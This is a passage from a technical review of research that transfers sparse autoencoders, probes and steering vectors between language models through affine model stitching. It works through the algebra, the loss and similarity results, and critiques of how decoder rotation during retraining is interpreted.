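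This loss does not include the models' predictions. Chen and colleagues chose the squared error to avoid the extra computation of training the maps to predict the next token, which would require sending gradients through the later layers of both models. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and excluded special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.

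To decide which layers to connect, they picked a layer in A more or less arbitrarily and searched B for the layer most similar to it by *SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). SVCCA keeps the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best across the two layers, and averages the correlations. SVCCA suits an affine stitch because the score depends on how linearly related two layers are, not on their coordinates. This paired layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 4 of Pythia-160m, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of the small Gemma with layer 33 of the large one.

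This way of choosing layers may be unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested a similarity measure closely related to SVCCA on image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. It identified the corresponding layer 12.5% of the time in networks with eight blocks and 8.3% of the time in networks with twelve, the same rates as guessing. SVCCA itself may do better, and models of different depths have no layers that correspond exactly. But the SAE might have worked better in a layer of B other than the one with the highest score.

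### Rewriting the weights

To use A's SAE on an activation $h_B$, translate the activation down, apply the SAE, and translate the reconstruction back up. Every step except the activation function $\sigma$ is affine, so the maps can merge with the SAE's own weights. Start from the SAE in row notation, $\text{SAE}(h) = \sigma(h W_e + b_e) W_d + b_d$, and substitute:

$$\begin{aligned}
T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h_B))\big)
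&= \text{SAE}(h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)\,P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \\
&= \Big(\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow) W_e + b_e\big) W_d + b_d\Big) P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \\
&= \sigma\big(h_B\, P_\downarrow W_e + b_\downarrow W_e + b_e\big)\, W_d P_\uparrow + b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line writes out the two maps, the second writes out the SAE, and the third multiplies out the brackets. The last line is again an SAE, now with inputs and outputs in B's space, and its weights are

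$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \qquad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow .$$

The rewriting is exact, so each latent of the transferred SAE fires on $h_B$ just as the original latent would on the translated activation. The $k$ of a TopK SAE and the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE therefore carry over unchanged. The rewriting fails if the SAE first rescales each activation by its own spread, because that step is not affine. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released include this step, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

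The new encoder depends only on the map down, and the new decoder directions depend only on the map up. These maps are separate matrices with separate errors, so a latent can fire on the right tokens in B but write in a poor direction, or write in a good direction but fire on the wrong tokens.

A small case shows the formulas at work. Let A have two dimensions and B three, with

$$P_\uparrow = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_\uparrow = (1, 0, 1), \qquad
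P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_\downarrow = (-1, 0).$$

Going up and back down returns every activation of A to itself. Let A's SAE use ReLU, with zero biases and three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The transferred weights are

$$W_e' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_e' = (-1, 0, 1), \qquad
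W_d' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_d' = (1, 0, 1).$$

For the activation $h_B$ = (4, 6, 2), the encoder gives (3, 3, −3) + (−1, 0, 1) = (2, 3, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 3, 0). The decoder outputs 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (3, 6, 3). The long route gives the same result. It translates $h_B$ down to (2, 3), reconstructs that perfectly with the original SAE, and translates (2, 3) up to (3, 6, 3).

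The reconstruction misses $h_B$ by (1, 0, −1), although A's SAE made no error. $P_\downarrow$ sends the direction (1, 0, −1) to zero, so no transferred latent can respond to it, and no combination of the decoder directions can produce it.

Transfer can also change the angles between latents. In the example, the direction (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to both of the first two decoder vectors. It becomes (1, 2, 1), which is 55 degrees from the first translated vector and 35 degrees from the second. Latents that are close together in A may therefore be farther apart in B, and comparing cosines within the two SAEs does not show which latents survived.

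### What the transfer costs

Chen and colleagues first tested the maps without any SAE. They ran the early layers of one model, translated the activations, and fed them into the later layers of the other model to complete the prediction. The table shows the next-token loss, which is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave the correct token. A rise of 0.69 means this probability has typically halved. In the round trips, the activations go through both maps and return to the model that produced them.

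| Next-token loss | Pythia 70m / 160m | GPT-2 small / medium | Gemma-2 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| B alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| A's early layers, B's later layers | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| B's early layers, A's later layers | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Round trip from A | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Round trip from B | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as performing close to the intact ones. That's fair for GPT-2, where the small model's early layers and the medium model's later layers together do about as well as the small model alone. It is generous for the Gemma pair, whose hybrid has a loss 0.76 higher than the small model's. In every pair, the small model's early half does at least as well with its own later half as with the larger model's.

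Next, they ran the transferred SAEs on B without further training. The table compares them with the original SAEs on A. The loss increase is how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Original on A → transferred to B | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of unexplained variance | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.42 |
| Loss increase | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.85 |
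| Active latents per token | 16 → 16 | 32 → 32 | 77.2 → 74.7 |
| Dead latents | 5.2% → 2.9% | under 1% → under 1% | 1.5% → 3.5% |

The transferred SAEs do much better than random ones but are not usable as they stand. In the Pythia pair, the transferred SAE explains less than half of the variance in B's activations, but most of its latents stay alive. In the Gemma SAE, the number of latents active per token hardly changes, even though its thresholds allow that number to vary.

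Part of the reason is that $P_\downarrow W_e$ and $W_d P_\uparrow$ each pass through A's space, so neither can have a rank above $d_A$. The transferred decoder directions therefore span at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions, 768 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024, or 2,304 of the larger Gemma's 3,584. Adding latents to A's SAE would not help, because their transferred directions would lie in the same subspace. Training the SAE further in B can lift the limit, because the updates are not confined to that subspace.

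But the rank limit alone cannot explain the Pythia and GPT-2 results. The round trip from B passes through the same bottleneck and raises the loss by only 0.15 for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2. Adding the loss increase that the original SAE causes in A gives 0.51 and 0.12, far below the 2.16 and 0.96 that the transferred SAEs cause. For Gemma, the same sum is 0.80, close to the actual 0.85. (Loss increases need not add up neatly, so this is only a rough accounting.)

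The remainder probably arises because the SAE was trained to reconstruct A's real activations, but after the transfer it receives B's activations translated into A's space. The inversion penalty may make this mismatch worse. It rewards maps that preserve information about B during the round trip, and they could do this by placing the information along directions that A rarely uses. The map up could recover that information directly, but an SAE trained on A would probably not have learned those directions and would discard it.

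### Which latents keep their role

To see how individual latents fared, Chen and colleagues compared their effects much as Bricken and colleagues had done across their two transformers. A latent's *attribution score* on a token is its activation multiplied by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. The *attribution correlation* of latent $i$ is the correlation of this score between the two models over many tokens $t$:

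$$\text{Corr}_t\Big( f_i(h_A^{t})\, v_{i,\,t+1}, \;\; f_i'(h_B^{t})\, v'_{i,\,t+1} \Big),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the activations of the original and transferred latents, and $v_{i,\,t+1}$ and $v'_{i,\,t+1}$ are their logit weights for the next token. The latent's index survives the transfer, so the calculation needs no matching. A high value requires the latent to fire on similar tokens in both models and to push towards the right next token by similar relative amounts. It does not cover effects that pass through later layers, which matter a good deal for a latent in the middle of a model.

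Most latents scored far above the level of a random stitch. Some scored near zero, and others appeared to have flipped sign.

Chen and colleagues then divided the latents into two kinds. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar, punctuation and function words but replacing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent *structural* if it fired consistently across all versions of a sentence and *semantic* if it did not. For example, a latent that fires on nouns after "the" was structural, and one for geometric concepts was semantic. Some of the labels are odd. A latent that fires only on "But" counts as structural if every version of a sentence begins with that word.

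Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic latents had attribution correlations near the top of the range, but many others had correlations near the bottom. This pattern was clearest for the GPT-2 pair, and the other pairs were broadly similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings while representing grammar much as the smaller one does.

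This explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one based on frequency. Structural latents fire more often, as Chen and colleagues note, and a map trained on squared error reduces its error more by preserving directions that are often in use. The sorting method also favours frequent latents. A latent that fires on a random 10% of tokens, regardless of grammar or meaning, would fire at least once in each of the six versions of a 20-token sentence about 46% of the time. At 1% of tokens, the figure drops to about 4 times in 100,000. Comparing structural and semantic latents that fire equally often would show how much of the difference has to do with meaning.

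Attribution correlation works poorly for latents that barely favour any particular token, so Chen and colleagues checked two such types separately. *Entropy* latents have large decoder vectors that lie mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on token scores. Earlier work links them to the model's confidence rather than its choice of token. The researchers found two entropy latents in GPT-2 small, and both kept these properties in GPT-2 medium.

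An *attention-deactivation* latent effectively switches off an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, by making it attend to the start of the text, where there is usually little information to move. Chen and colleagues found one such latent in GPT-2 small. After the transfer, removing its contribution to the input of one head in GPT-2 medium reduced that head's attention to the first token, as expected if the latent had kept its role. But removing it had the opposite effect on another head. GPT-2 medium has 224 heads from layer 10 onwards, so finding one that responds as expected is weak evidence that the latent kept its role, unless unrelated latents do worse in the same search.

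### Probes and steering vectors

The maps can also carry single directions between models. A direction is a difference between activations, so the constant shift cancels and only the matrix is needed. A vector $v$ that steers A becomes $vP_\uparrow$ in B. A *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, can run on B's activations after they are mapped down to A.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification datasets. They selected the few SAE latents that best separated the two classes in Pythia-70m, trained a probe on them there, and applied it to Pythia-160m without retraining. On most datasets the transferred probe did better than a probe on random latents, but it did poorly on code and language identification. Retraining the probe on the same transferred latents brought performance close to that of an SAE trained on Pythia-160m, including on code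 and language identification. The latents therefore still carried the information, but the probe's old weights no longer fitted them. A probe trained on all of Pythia-70m's activations, without an SAE, also reached about the accuracy of one trained on Pythia-160m.

The steering test measured how often vectors made the Gemma models answer English prompts in one of 20 other languages. On average, vectors transferred from the large model to the small one produced the target language in about 29% of responses, against 54% for vectors computed in the small model. In the other direction the averages were 22% and 32%, but the results differed sharply between two groups of languages. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vectors succeeded in 53% to 69% of responses and the large model's own vectors in only 7% to 9%. For the other 16 languages, the transferred vectors averaged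 13% and the large model's own averaged 37%. Among those 16, using transferred vectors lowered the success rate from 85% to 83% for German and from 87% to 4% for Greek.

Vectors for languages that are more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on that same corpus, so a failure in Greek may be due to too little Greek training text and does not show that the two models represent Greek differently. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages, particularly from the small model to the large one. The researchers conjecture that this is because these vectors depend on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which were absent from the maps' training data.

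### Whether a good stitch shows shared features

Chen and colleagues treat successful stitching as evidence for a weak form of *universality*, the idea that different models learn similar features. The usual reasoning is that an affine map is too simple to do much of the computation itself, so if it connects two models, they must already represent the same things in similar ways. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give several counterexamples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one classifier on patches of plain colour and another on grey handwritten digits. They then connected the first half of the colour network to the second half of the digit network with a simple trained layer, and the hybrid classified colours with 100% accuracy because the layer passed each colour to the digit network as if it were one of the ten digits. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself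 and trained the layer to shift every label by one, so that a picture of a 7 was classified as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random noise, arranged in one cluster per class. When they stitched the noise into the later layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the resulting model reached 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the intact classifier on real images. They think stitching succeeds mainly because the representations form well-separated clusters, regardless of what information separates them. They also say that not everything can be stitched, since the noise failed in the earliest layers, for example.

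In all these cases, the connecting layer was trained on the final answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls this *task loss matching* and distinguishes it from *direct matching*, which trains the layer to reproduce the second network's activations. Tedeschini's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, shows how much a layer trained by task loss matching can do between language models. Tedeschini set out to extend Chen and colleagues' approach across model families, using Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. He trained a separate SAE on each model and used next-token loss to learn an affine map from one model's latents to another's.

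The hybrids reached a loss of about 3.26, compared with 2.23 to 2.42 for the receiving models alone. The relative drop in performance was similar to that in Chen and colleagues' Gemma pair, but this result required training the map directly on the measure used in the test and using only 32-token sequences that both tokenizers split identically. Maps trained on unfiltered text gave losses of 6.3 to 7.1.

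Tedeschini got his strangest result when he mistakenly decoded the receiving model's outputs with the first model's tokenizer. The same token number usually stands for different text in the two tokenizers, yet the hybrid still wrote coherent English. The map had learned to make the receiving model output token numbers that were correct in the first model's vocabulary. This is much like shifting every digit label by one, and it is hard to see how shared features alone could produce it. The map was also very large. With SAEs eight times as wide as the activations, a full matrix from Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-3B has more than 500 million weights, while the Pythia map $P_\uparrow$ has about 393,000.

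Chen and colleagues' stitch is less open to this objection because it uses direct matching. It has to predict the other model's activation for each token, so it cannot relabel the inputs arbitrarily. Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods by stitching layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching always gave this result, but task loss matching did so only 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% of the time in a vision transformer. They argue that task loss matching creates activations that are unlike any the second network normally produces but happen to lead to good answers. Tedeschini's plots fit this account, since the translated activations form a cluster apart from the receiving model's own activations for the same tokens.

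Direct matching can also overstate how similar two models are. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained an image classifier on pictures in which the colour of a few added pixels revealed the class. Without those pixels, the classifier did barely better than chance. In the deeper layers, direct matching still rated it as highly similar to a classifier trained on ordinary pictures.

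Athanasiadis and colleagues address this problem by checking whether the two networks also ignore the same differences between inputs. For each training image, they start from noise and construct a second input that the first network represents almost identically to the original. They fit the stitch on these constructed inputs and test it on normal images. If the second network represents the constructed input and the original image differently, the stitch learns the wrong targets and fails the test. Under this test, the similarity of the pixel-reading classifier to the ordinary one fell to chance. They worked only with image classifiers. A version for language models would be harder to build, because text cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can.

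An easier control is to fit the stitch to a randomly initialised model. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a way to measure how much the map learns by itself. The control matters particularly for language models, because even an untrained transformer carries each token's identity in its residual stream, and an affine map could use that to predict a fair part of another model's activations. Chen and colleagues compared their attribution correlations to those from a random stitch, but that comparison does not test for this because a random map is not fitted to any activations.

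Even if a stitch passed these tests, we would know little about how well it preserves rare latents. Suppose a direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance in B's activations. A map that lost it completely would add only 0.001 to the fraction of unexplained variance, too little to notice beside the 0.39 to 0.52 that the transferred SAEs already leave unexplained. The latents that use that direction could be useless in B even though the stitch looked good overall.

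## Retraining the decoder after a stitch

A transferred SAE is not usable as it stands, so Chen and colleagues trained it further in the larger model and compared that run with one started from random weights. The stitched run needed less computation to reach good reconstruction, and its decoder directions rotated less during training. The saving is useful to anyone who already has an SAE for the smaller model. The smaller rotation is weak evidence that latents keep their identity when they move between models, because a latent can stay close to its starting direction for several reasons unrelated to its meaning.

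### The training runs and the compute they saved

For this experiment, Chen and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m in five sizes, from 4,096 to 65,536 latents. They then transferred the SAEs to Pythia-160m and continued training both the encoder and the decoder there. The runs they describe in most detail used SAEs with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active on each token, and lasted up to 4 billion tokens, or 120,000 steps at a constant learning rate. They rescaled the decoder vectors to length one after every step. They left out the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents because it would have complicated their estimates of compute.

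The stitched start needed 30–50% less computation than the random start to reach an explained variance of around 90%. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) gives the saving as 50%, the top of this range. The comparison includes the computation for fitting the stitch, which Chen, Merullo and colleagues put at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations, about 1% of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE run on Pythia-160m. For small SAEs, which take little computation to train, fitting the stitch took more computation than the better start saved.

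The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the smaller model's SAE, which is 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for a full run. If someone wants SAEs for both models, saving 30–50% of the compute on the larger one reduces the total by roughly 18–30%. If they only want the larger model's SAE, training the smaller one first uses more compute than it saves. The estimates also assume that the activations of both models are already stored.

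Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the GPT-2 pair, with 32 active latents and 2 billion tokens, and again found a saving. For each pair they fitted curves of the form $L(C) \approx A\,C^{-\beta}$, where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $C$ the compute. The exponent $\beta$ was smaller from the stitched start in both pairs: 0.14 against 0.16 for Pythia, and 0.10 against 0.15 for GPT-2. The fitted curves therefore get closer as compute grows. This could mean that the advantage fades with longer training, but it could also be an artefact of the fit, which ignores the minimum possible error and so makes a run that is already nearer that minimum look flatter.

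A better starting point can speed up training without changing where it ends. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the decoder of a TopK SAE to initialize another method, which alternates between solving for sparse activations and updating the directions. A score for how well the learned features correlate with the true ones rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds. With a random start, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94, but both starts converged to the same optimum. Chen and colleagues' compute curves would look much the same whether their two starts ended in the same directions or in different ones.

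Explained variance on raw activations can also make an SAE look better than it is, because a few huge activations can dominate the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls the remaining signal content. In the standard setting, its GPT-2 SAEs left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of the variance in content. In one extreme setting, almost no latents fired and the SAE missed the content entirely, but it still left under 5% of the total unexplained and would have passed a 90% threshold. Chen and colleagues did train on unnormalised activations, but their GPT-2 small SAE leaves 11% unexplained, which is much closer to the 15% for content than to the 0.7% for the total, so huge activations probably dominate their measure less.

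### How far the directions turned

For the SAEs with 32,768 latents, Chen and colleagues computed the cosine between each latent's decoder direction at the start of training and its direction at the final checkpoint. Overall, the cosines were higher from the stitched start than from the random one. They present the cosines as a histogram without averages, so we can tell which start gave higher values but not the typical angle. They conclude that the stitch places latents closer to their final directions.

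A random start is a weak control for this because random directions contain no information about Pythia-160m, while the map up was fitted to that model's activations. The transferred decoder vectors therefore tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most, and this would be true even if the stitch had mixed up which latent was which. A start that matched only those high-variance directions might also have rotated less than a random one.

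Such starts are easy to make. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated the covariance of a model's activations from 100,000 tokens and drew random directions with the same covariance. An earlier post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, tried initializing the dictionary with samples of the activations, or with the main axes of such a sample. If the stitched directions rotated less than directions from these starts, the stitch would have to be providing information beyond the general shape of the activation space.

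Korznikov and colleagues also raise a more serious difficulty. They observed that the SAE loss levels off early in training, while the decoder vectors are still near their starting positions. To test how much this matters, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with randomly initialized decoder vectors and required each vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is an angle of at most about 37 degrees. They projected back any vector that went past this limit.

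With 160 active latents per token, a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.79 under this constraint and 0.85 without it. Freezing the decoder completely lowered explained variance to 0.58. In another test, a language model described 200 latents from each SAE, and a second copy of the model tried to predict from the descriptions which texts activated the latents. For BatchTopK, the predictions were right 88% of the time with the constraint and 90% without it.

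So an SAE can have a same-index cosine of at least 0.8 for every latent, and get good scores, even when its starting directions were random. The constraint did raise the unexplained variance from 0.15 to 0.21. Because Korznikov and colleagues imposed the limit, the experiment does not show how far the same latents would have turned without it. But it weakens the idea that each latent has a fixed final direction which a good start is closer to. A large SAE may have acceptable solutions near almost any start. If so, a latent may stay close to its transferred direction just because an acceptable solution was nearby.

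An SAE trained from scratch might learn different directions. Measuring how far the stitched latents rotate during retraining can't rule this out, because it compares the SAE only with its own earlier state. The possibility is realistic, since SAEs trained from different seeds disagree on many of their directions.

### Dead latents that the stitch passes on

Without an auxiliary loss, a dead latent never changes during training, so its same-index cosine is 1. A latent that was dead in Pythia-70m will usually be dead in Pythia-160m too, because the transfer preserves the condition under which it fires. Chen and colleagues found more dead latents in their wider SAEs on the small model. The stitched runs inherited them and ended with more dead latents than the runs from random weights. Restoring the auxiliary loss might fix this, but they did not test it.

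If a fifth of the latents were dead, with a cosine of 1, and the rest had an average cosine of 0.6, the average over all latents would be 0.68. Chen and colleagues avoided this by removing dead latents from the histogram, but that does not remove latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires in only a handful of batches gets few useful updates, so it may stay near its starting direction for almost the same reason as a dead one. Plotting rotation against firing frequency would show how much of the peak near 1 consists of these rarely firing latents.

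The filter also removes different latents from the two runs, and more of them from the stitched run. The latents that remain in the stitched run were useful in both models and are plausibly the ones that needed to move least. The number of living latents beside each histogram would help, as would the share of all latents, including dead ones, that both stayed alive and ended close to where they started.

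Some of the extra dead latents may come not from inheritance but from a mismatch between the stitched encoder and decoder, which come from separate maps. In the random start, the encoder was the transpose of the decoder, which helps keep latents alive.

Restoring the auxiliary loss would change how the cosines should be interpreted. A revived latent takes on whatever direction reduces the remaining error, so a low cosine would mean that a previously unused latent had come into use, not that a feature had been lost.

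### The ceiling set by the smaller model

Starting from the stitched decoder also has a disadvantage, because its directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model has. If a latent's best direction in the larger model lies partly outside that subspace, retraining has to rotate the latent's decoder direction.

Call the subspace $S$. Let $d^{0}$ be the latent's translated starting direction and $d$ its final direction, both of length one. Split the final direction into a part $p$ inside $S$ and a part $q$ perpendicular to it, so that $d = p + q$, and let $s = \lVert q \rVert^2$ be the share of the squared length that lies outside. Then $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 1 - s$. Because $d^{0}$ lies in $S$, it is perpendicular to $q$, and

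$$d^{0} \cdot d = d^{0} \cdot p \le \lVert p \rVert = \sqrt{1 - s}.$$

The cosine reaches this limit only if the part of the final direction inside $S$ still points exactly along the starting direction.

| Share of squared length outside the subspace | Highest possible same-index cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.82 |
| 0.51 | 0.70 |

If the final directions were uniformly random, on average $1 - 512/768$, or one third, of their squared length would lie outside the subspace that comes from Pythia-70m. This share varies little between random directions in 768 dimensions, so the ceiling would be about 0.82 for nearly every latent. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.87 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.80 for the Gemma pair.

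The real ceiling is probably higher, because the maps were fitted to reproduce the larger model's activations, so $S$ should contain much more than its proportional share of their variance, and because training starts inside $S$. But the transferred decoder vectors cannot reconstruct any variation outside $S$. The first updates will start to reduce that error, so we should expect at least some latents to move out of $S$. A run from random weights has no such ceiling, which if anything makes it a little more impressive that the stitched latents turned less.

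The split also gives a better way to report rotation. The same-index cosine is the product of two numbers:

$$d^{0} \cdot d = \sqrt{1 - s}\;\times\;\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $d^{0}$ and $p$, that is, the rotation within the subspace. Suppose that two latents both end with a cosine of 0.8. One has $s = 0.36$ and $\varphi = 0$. It has kept its translated direction and added a component that the smaller model had no room for. The other has $s = 0$ and $\varphi$ = 37 degrees, so it has turned towards a different direction that was available from the start. A histogram of cosines puts them in the same bar. Computing $s$ takes only the final decoder and the map up, and it would show which kind of movement is more common.

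### Retraining the decoder alone

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together, which makes a rotation hard to interpret. A decoder direction might rotate because the latent now fires on different tokens, or because the larger model represents the same tokens differently. Freezing the transferred encoder and training only the decoder would rule out the first explanation, since the latent would keep firing on the same inputs at the same strength.

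It would also turn the training into a problem with a known answer. Keep the convention in which activations are rows. Collect the larger model's activations on many tokens in a matrix $X$, with one row per token, and the latents' activations on the same tokens in a matrix $F$. With the encoder frozen, $F$ is constant, even for TopK, because the encoder alone decides which latents are among the largest $k$. Training the decoder then means minimising

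$$\lVert X - F\,W_d - \mathbf{1}\,b_d \rVert^2$$

over the decoder matrix $W_d$ and bias $b_d$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is ordinary linear regression, with the latents as predictors. Subtract from every column of $X$ and $F$ its average, call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde F$, and set the derivative with respect to $W_d$ to zero:

$$\tilde F^{\top}\tilde F\,W_d = \tilde F^{\top}\tilde X
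\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
W_d = (\tilde F^{\top}\tilde F)^{-1}\,\tilde F^{\top}\tilde X .$$

The inverse exists as long as no latent's activation is exactly a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The loss is convex, so the solution is then unique, and a decoder trained to convergence reaches it whether it starts from the transferred directions, random ones or zero. The same-index cosine would therefore measure how closely the directions given by the map up matched the regression's solution, and it could not show that a direction was stable under retraining.

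Consider a latent that never fires together with any other. Its decoder vector in the solution is an average of the activations on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(x_t - b_d)}{\sum_t f_i(x_t)^2}.$$

Suppose the bias is zero, the transferred direction is (1, 0), and in the larger model the latent fires with strength 1 on two equally common inputs, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The retrained direction is their average, (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of 0.894. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8/0.894 = 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. This is below a threshold of 0.9, even though the latent fires on exactly the same inputs as before.

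Now suppose the encoder also trains, and changes until the latent fires only on (1, 0). The best decoder direction is again (1, 0), so the same-index cosine is 1, even though the latent no longer fires on half of its original inputs. Judging the two cases by decoder rotation would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

When latents do fire together, each decoder direction depends on $r_i$, the part of that latent's activation that cannot be predicted from the others: $d_i = \sum_t r_i(t)\,x_t \,/ \sum_t r_i(t)^2$. A decoder direction can therefore turn because *other* latents fire differently in the larger model. For example, if a latent for French text and a latent for accented letters start to fire together more often, the French latent's direction may change even if its own activations do not.

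The solution is not unique in some cases that matter for real SAEs. A dead latent contributes a column of zeros to $F$, so the regression does not constrain its direction, and gradient descent leaves that direction unchanged. If two latents always fire in the same proportion, the data determine only the sum of their contributions, and the split between them depends on the initialization. Rare latents do have a unique solution, but they may take a very long time to reach it. Under plain gradient descent, an isolated latent converges at a rate proportional to its average squared activation, so a latent that fires a thousand times less often, at the same strength, needs about a thousand times as many steps. Optimizers that adapt the step size narrow this gap.

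The decoder vectors must also be free to change length. The training recipe of Chen and colleagues rescales them to length one after each step, but with a frozen encoder, this constraint would mean the fit was no longer an ordinary regression. A latent that fires too strongly could not shorten its vector to compensate, so the vectors of other latents might change direction to cancel the excess. The set of unit vectors is also not convex, so different starting points could lead to different solutions. It is simpler to leave the lengths free and rescale only when comparing directions. With TopK, moving a decoder vector's length into the encoder before retraining would change how the latents rank and therefore which ones fire.

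Decoder-only training needs its own baseline, because an SAE with a poor encoder can score fairly well once its decoder is trained. Korznikov and colleagues froze an encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In the Gemma experiment, the JumpReLU version still explained 60% of the variance. With BatchTopK, about 30% of the latents had descriptions that predicted their activations with more than 70% accuracy. A transferred encoder should beat these results before anyone credits its performance to shared features.

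### Experiments that would settle what the rotation means

The most informative addition would be several fresh SAEs on the larger model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a suitable design. It trains TopK SAEs from three seeds with the same data, data order and hyperparameters. Its main experiment uses a model with 512-dimensional activations and compares six checkpoints between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. The paper also trains three SAEs on Pythia-160m with 64 active latents, the same sparsity as in the stitching experiment, but at layer 6 instead of layer 4.

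With fresh SAEs at the right layer, one could match each latent of the stitched SAE to its closest counterpart in each fresh SAE, then compare those scores with the scores between fresh SAEs. If the scores were similar, the stitch would have shortened training but still led to an ordinary solution. If the stitched SAE's scores were lower, its initialization would have led training to a solution that ordinary runs do not reach. One could also test whether the latents that rotated least are the ones that appear again in fresh runs. If they are not, low rotation is a poor guide to which latents to trust.

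A second set of runs would vary only the decoder's starting directions. Besides the covariance-matched directions, it should include the transferred decoder with its rows shuffled, so that each encoder direction is paired with another latent's decoder direction. The shuffled start has the same set of decoder directions and the same ceiling as the intact start. If its latents turned much further, the cause would have to be the loss of the original pairing between encoder and decoder directions, a part of a latent's identity that a random start cannot test.

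One could separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's by keeping the transferred encoder and replacing the transferred decoder with one trained from random values. *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar for a different purpose. It repeatedly trains an SAE, selects a core of useful latents and carries only their encoder vectors into the next round, reinitializing the decoder each time. In a stitched SAE with a frozen encoder, the new decoder and the transferred one should converge to the same directions, by the regression argument. Latents whose directions do not converge are dead, redundant or undertrained, and any average rotation should exclude them.

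Fixing the decoder directions at their transferred values and training everything else would show how much the reconstruction depends on their movement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did this for a single direction in GPT-2, the one aligned with the main axis of variation. The median SAE left 16.5% of the content variance unexplained with a prepared initialization and the direction free to move, and 17.4% with the direction fixed, so letting that direction move improved reconstruction only slightly. Fixing all the transferred directions would hurt reconstruction more, because the decoder would have to stay in the smaller model's subspace. Letting each vector change only outside the subspace would show how much of the improvement comes from the missing dimensions and how much from rotation within the subspace.

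All these runs should record which tokens activate each latent before and after retraining. The overlap between the two sets of tokens distinguishes the two cases in the worked example, where the decoder cosine gives the wrong answer. Before retraining, Chen and colleagues measured how well activations and their effects carried over, but their only evidence about individual latents after retraining is the decoder directions.

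## Further training, and changes in the model itself

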